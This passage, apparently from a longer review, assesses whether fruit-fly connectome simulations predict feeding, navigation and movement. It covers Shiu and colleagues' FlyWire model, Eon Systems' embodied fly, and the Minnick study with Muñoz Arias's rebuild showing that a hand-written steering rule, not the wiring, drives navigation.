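Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% were correct. Excluding the screen, where "no" was usually the right answer, 84% were correct. Making each synapse 30% weaker or stronger, with the sensory input adjusted to compensate, lowered the overall accuracy only to 85% or 88%. So the results did not depend on a lucky choice of synapse strength, the model's free parameter.

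Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Biologists had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to low levels of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed MN9, though not enough to override the response to strong sugar. Experiments on live flies confirmed both predictions. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons make 103 and 78 synapses onto the same cell. These counts suggest that both groups should activate it, but the model predicted that only the first would do so strongly, and calcium imaging confirmed this. In the model, three inhibitory neurons hold back the second group, although nobody has yet tested that explanation in flies.

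The model's failures mostly result from what it leaves out. Its neurons are silent until stimulated, and inhibiting a silent neuron does nothing. In real flies, activating an inhibitory cell type called Phantom causes proboscis extension. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron, Scapula, which normally restrains the feeding pathway. In the model, Scapula is already silent, so inhibiting it can't cause proboscis extension.

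Neuropeptides probably also explain why the Usnea neurons matter for feeding in real flies but hardly at all in the model. Disabling a gene in these neurons that flies need to process neuropeptides had the same effect on feeding as silencing the neurons. Another weakness is that the model treats glutamate as inhibitory, though it can be either excitatory or inhibitory in real flies. Treating it as excitatory instead raised the false alarm rate in the screen from 1% to 16% and abolished the inhibitory effect of bitter tastes.

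### Why feeding is an easier test than the whole brain

A model with one free parameter did well in the fly, while a simulation based on the wiring did badly in the much smaller worm. Much of the difference comes from what each was tested on. Randi and colleagues scored the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons, while Shiu and colleagues mostly tested whether a neuron would respond, or whether activating or silencing it would change the output. The worm simulation also did better than chance on the coarser question of which pairs would respond more strongly.

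The feeding pathway is also short, and FlyWire includes both its taste inputs and its motor neurons. A short pathway helps because errors build up with each step. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each step right, it has a 73% chance of getting three steps right and a 35% chance of getting ten right. Real circuits also loop back, which gives errors more chances to spread.

Even with sugar input at 200 Hz, only 455 neurons fired in the simulated brain, fewer than 0.4% of the total. A living fly's brain is active all the time, and its activity depends on hunger, movement and recent experience. Shiu and colleagues caution that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate, so the 91% should not be read as a measure of how well it simulates the brain's activity.

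The fly's visual system is a harder test. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024) describes a model with the measured wiring of 64 cell types. The team trained the model's unknown parameters on a visual task. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports that 50 versions of the model almost entirely matched the motion pathway's activity in 26 earlier studies. But Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin of Stanford found that predictions from the connectome often failed on the details when they recorded from many cell types in the medulla, a visual region that has at least 100. Cell types that shared some of their inputs did not necessarily respond alike. Clandinin thinks such simulations can give a "sketch" of what a brain area does but are not useful at a finer resolution.

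*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring how strongly each neuron affects the others in a living fly, information that the wiring diagram leaves out. The resulting "effectome" would be similar to Randi and colleagues' atlas for the worm. The connectome would make the task more manageable by narrowing down which effects to look for.

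## Can a fly's wiring diagram run a simulated body?

FlyWire does not include the ventral nerve cord, which holds the motor neurons of the legs and wings. A simulation built on it can produce a command to walk, but its makers have to supply whatever turns that command into steps.

### Eon Systems' fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a startup that wants to emulate brains, released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, called the fly "a real uploaded animal", according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026).

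Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives the technical details. The brain is the FlyWire model by Shiu and colleagues, and Shiu is on Eon's team. The body is NeuroMechFly, an existing 87-joint simulation that academic researchers based on an X-ray scan of a real fly. The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds.

Sugar on the simulated legs or proboscis activates taste neurons in the brain model, and virtual dust activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae. Eon also feeds in activity from a separate model of the fly's visual system, but describes this as somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on behaviour.

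For output, the program reads only a few neurons. The descending neuron oDN1 sets forward speed, DNa01 and DNa02 set turning, and a few antennal descending neurons start grooming. The motor neuron MN9 starts feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons. The company compares descending neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, and it chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. The brain model influences when the fly walks, turns or grooms, but not how its legs move. Controllers adapted from NeuroMechFly and trained to imitate real flies determine the leg movements.

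Eon Systems acknowledges most of this. It says that the model has only a handful of behaviours and largely lacks learning, hunger and other internal states, and that the demonstration is not "a proof that structure alone is sufficient" to recover everything a fly does. These limitations are hard to reconcile with calling the model an uploaded animal.

The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, disputed the claim in an article titled *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. It argues that a simulated body with walking and grooming built in can turn almost any signal into plausible behaviour, even the output of a random number generator. The environment may also be so simple that only one action makes sense at each moment. The foundation wants emulations judged on whether their internal activity matches a real fly's, for example in the circuit that acts as the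 fly's compass.

The foundation did not test its random number generator, and Eon does not mention a rewired control, so it is unknown how much the wiring contributes to the video. It probably contributes something, because Shiu and colleagues had already found that the path from sugar to MN9 depends on the real connections. But they found this without a body, and adding a body that can already walk provides little further evidence.

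According to M2now's *Flies In The Machine*, Eon next aims to emulate a mouse brain, which has roughly 70 million neurons, 560 times as many as the fly's.

### When training does the work

The digital sphinx, the simulated fly that walked using a worm's wiring diagram, was partly a response to Eon. One *eLife* reviewer agreed with Brunton and colleagues' criticism of Eon, but pointed out that it also applies to academic models that use reinforcement learning to fill in missing parameters.

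Another reviewer doubted that the sphinx was "scientifically meaningless", as its makers called it. Real flies may also walk by converting a simple rhythm into coordinated leg movements, so the trained network could be doing something similar to a fly's own circuits. The reviewer also asked whether the results would have let anyone tell a meaningful model from a meaningless one if the team had put a fly's brain in the middle and connected the senses properly.

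Comparison with a rewired network given the same training partly answers this question. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a network wired like a fly's brain to control a simulated fly. They gave the same training to a rewired version and to an ordinary artificial neural network. The errors below are in degrees.

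| Network | Angle error, walking straight at 2 cm/s | Angle error, turning sharply at 3 cm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Fly wiring | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| Rewired | 7.8 | 13.6 |
| Ordinary neural network | 6.8 | 13.9 |

All three networks could make the simulated body walk, but the one with the fly's wiring steered it better and learned faster. A trained input layer compressed all the sensory input into a short list of numbers and sent the same list to every sensory neuron, so neurons for smell and touch received identical signals. The advantage therefore does not show that the fly's circuits were doing their usual jobs.

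### Two maps that include the nerve cord

Two newer connectomes cover both the brain and the nerve cord. BANC, short for Brain And Nerve Cord, comes from one adult female. MaleCNS comes from one adult male, and Berg, Beckett and colleagues published it in September 2026 in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. MaleCNS has 166,700 neurons, according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. With either map, a modeller can follow a signal from a sense organ through the brain to a leg's motor neurons.

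Enthusiasts soon had models based on MaleCNS playing Doom and Beat Saber, but Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations with available code lacked a full loop from sensation to movement.

The new maps still leave out gap junctions, and their synapse counts are hard to compare. MaleCNS has about 124 million synapses and BANC about 42 million, even though they have similar numbers of neurons. Most of the difference probably comes from how the two teams detected synapses.

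### An untrained fly that finds its food

In the most ambitious test of BANC so far, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues used the connectome to control NeuroMechFly without training anything (*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, October 2026). Their network has 172,433 units and uses Shiu and colleagues' neuron model with its parameters unchanged.

Two hand-written rules connect the network to the body. The input rule converts smells and approaching objects into firing rates for sensory neurons. The output rule steers the body and uses the activity of the leg motor neurons to set the size of each leg's steps. NeuroMechFly's own controller supplies the stepping rhythm.

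Twenty simulated flies each explored nine arenas containing a total of 32 odour sources, many of them behind walls. On average, the flies reached 95% of the sources. They reached 18% with rewired networks and 11% with the mushroom body removed. A random walk reached 7%.

The team also recorded the commands sent to the legs and replayed them to a fly that had its senses disconnected and started facing 30 degrees to one side. This fly reached 2% of an arena's sources, compared with 94% for a fly with working senses and the same starting direction.

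These results seem to show that the fly's wiring can navigate. The steering rule suggests otherwise. When the smell is stronger on one side, the rule multiplies the steps on that side by

1 − 0.8 × e × v

and never lets them fall below 30% of their normal size. Here e measures how uneven the smell is, from 0 to 1, and v is what the team calls the valence. To calculate v, the program takes the output neurons of the mushroom body, subtracts the spikes of those that promote avoidance from the spikes of those that promote approach, and divides by a constant.

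Suppose the smell is 0.2% stronger on the left. The rule greatly amplifies small differences, so e is 0.76. With the real wiring, the valence averaged 1.41, which puts the formula's result below the minimum. The left legs therefore take the minimum step, 30% of normal size, and the fly turns sharply towards the smell. With a rewired network, the valence averaged 0.11, so the left legs take steps of 93% of normal size and the fly hardly turns.

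The network receives almost no information about direction. In this example, its left and right smell neurons fire at 120.16 and 119.84 spikes per second. The hand-written rule detects which side smells stronger and turns the fly towards it. The network contributes only v, which barely changed. Together, the mushroom body's output neurons averaged between 153.7 and 154.9 spikes per time step in every run with the real wiring.

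One reason for this constancy is that the smell circuit gets stuck in an active state. Once the circuit is active, about two-thirds of the mushroom body's main neurons keep firing even without a smell. In real flies, 5% to 10% of them respond to a given smell. Minnick and colleagues trace the problem to a group of excitatory neurons that, in real flies, act partly through gap junctions. The model treats all their chemical synapses as strong excitation, which creates a self-sustaining loop.

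Minnick and colleagues knew how much the steering rule mattered. In a smaller arena with three sources, they fixed the valence at 1.44 by hand. The rewired flies then reached 2.55 sources on average instead of 0.10, and flies with no mushroom body reached all three instead of none. The team acknowledges that it has not shown the connectome computes the turn, but its conclusion that the navigation "comes from the measured wiring" is too strong.

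### What the rebuild refutes

A month later, in *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt the system from its published description and separated the effect of the rule from that of the wiring. The table gives the average number of sources reached, out of 32.

| Condition | Original | Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.3 | 22.8 |
| Rewired | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Mushroom body removed | 3.5 | 2.7 |
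| Random walk | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Real wiring, smell rule switched off | – | 1.9 |
| Real wiring, valence fixed at 1 | – | 23.5 |
| Rewired, valence fixed at 1 | – | 22.9 |
| Mushroom body removed, valence fixed at 1 | – | 24.8 |

Without the smell rule, flies with the real wiring did no better than a random walk, although the network still produced its full valence. With the rule on and the valence fixed, the rewired flies did about as well as those with the real wiring, and the flies without a mushroom body did slightly better.

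The rebuild is not an exact replication. It reached 71% of the sources, compared with 95% in the original, and so missed the 15-point margin that Muñoz Arias had set in advance. The published description also omitted some details, such as the layout of the arenas. But the pattern across the first four conditions matched, and Minnick and colleagues' own experiment with a fixed valence supports the same conclusion. Both results indicate that the fly in this system can navigate with a constant positive number in place of its measured wiring.

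The finding that sensory feedback is needed still holds, because the replay experiment did not depend on where the steering came from. With the original scaling, the real wiring also produces a much larger valence than a rewired network, but this depends on how the modellers set the scaling constant. When Muñoz Arias ran MaleCNS in the same system and set the constant separately for each network, the rewired flies reached 23.6 sources and those with the real wiring reached 19.7.

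The rebuild did not test Minnick and colleagues' learning experiment, in which a simulated dopamine signal weakened some of the synapses onto the mushroom body's output neurons. After training, the valence fell from 1.41 to −0.33 and all 20 flies turned away from the smell. But the signal had the same effect when there was no smell, so the flies had not learned an association. They learned one only after the team reduced the strength of the overactive synapses in the smell circuit to 15%. The result also depended on how the team calculated the valence. In an earlier version, which added up the spikes of all the output neurons and let the signal reach more synapses, 19 of 20 trained flies still went to the source of the smell.

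Muñoz Arias also tried an interface much like Eon's, in which three types of descending neuron command NeuroMechFly's walking controller and no rule steers the fly towards smells. The flies reached 5.0 sources with BANC and 3.9 with MaleCNS. Replaying the same commands without sensory input worked about as well, so the flies were not navigating by smell. This result is a reason to run the same control on Eon's fly, though it does not test that fly directly, because Eon's fly follows taste and uses some different neurons.

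### What the wiring does on its own

Better evidence for the wiring comes from simpler tests. Minnick and colleagues stimulated 15 pathways with known functions in the network without a body. To pass, a pathway had to activate its target, fail to do so in a rewired network, and meet a criterion for the expected behaviour that the team had set in advance. Seven passed:

- two taste pathways, in which sugar activates MN9 and bitter tastes suppress the response
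- two visual routes to the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers the escape jump
- a command neuron type for grooming with the front legs
- two pathways for steering.

The steering results are weaker than they look. The stimulated neurons increased activity in the legs on their own side, which met the criterion, but in the simulated body this turns the fly the wrong way. Real flies turn by shortening their steps on that side, but the model's neurons can't reduce activity in legs that are already silent. When the team added a little random activity to every neuron, one of the steering neurons, DNa02, did suppress the legs on its own side, but not quite enough to meet the test's threshold.

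Pathways generally worked if they supplied at least 2% of the target's input synapses, and failed if they supplied 0.03% or less. One pathway between these levels, from the giant fibre to the motor neuron for jumping, also failed. The giant fibre supplies only 0.5% of that neuron's chemical input, because in real flies it also uses gap junctions. Adding a connection by hand to stand in for the missing gap junctions made the pathway work.

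The models are much less reliable for how strongly a neuron responds than for whether it responds. When the sugar neurons fired 200 times a second, MN9 fired 1.9 times a second in Minnick and colleagues' version of BANC, about 20 times in Muñoz Arias's, and more than 90 times in the FlyWire model. All three used the same equations for the neurons.

Muñoz Arias tested both connectomes in simulated bodies, with an AI coding assistant writing most of the code. Sugar made the proboscis extend in every run. Shuffling connections across the whole nervous system silenced MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, but shuffling them among neurons of the same type did not. The feeding response therefore depends on which types of neuron connect, not on which individual cells do.

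The wiring also produced a reflex. When a simulated force pushed a leg joint, the leg's sensors activated motor neurons that resisted the push. In MaleCNS, the joint moved 73% as far with the motors on as with them off, and in BANC it moved 88% as far. Muñoz Arias then replaced the actuators with different simulated muscles and electric motors. The reflex persisted in 39 of 40 combinations of connectome and actuator settings, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of one body model.

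Models have had more limited success in producing a rhythm for stepping. The spiking model produced one in at most 5% of 4,320 runs. Muñoz Arias got rhythms from most of the leg circuits in MaleCNS and half of those in BANC, but only by supplying a steady command from outside and switching to a rate model. In a rate model, each neuron has a smoothly changing firing rate instead of individual spikes. Shuffling the synapse counts almost abolished the rhythm, so it depends on the wiring.

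Neither connectome could make the fly stand or coordinate six legs to walk, and on the ground it tipped over. In flight, spikes from the motor neurons made the wings beat, but the fly tilted past 45 degrees within a quarter of a second. A hand-designed controller kept it upright for at most 0.54 seconds. With an existing flight controller trained by reinforcement learning, it flew, and stimulating a descending neuron called DNa04 turned it in the expected direction.

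Muñoz Arias suggests that coordination may be missing because synapse counts are poor estimates of synaptic strength, because the models lack neuromodulators and most gap junctions, or because the simulated body has the wrong mechanics. There is some evidence for the last problem, which a better wiring diagram would not fix. The simulated fly's rotation in flight slows by half in about half a wingbeat, compared with about two wingbeats in real flies.
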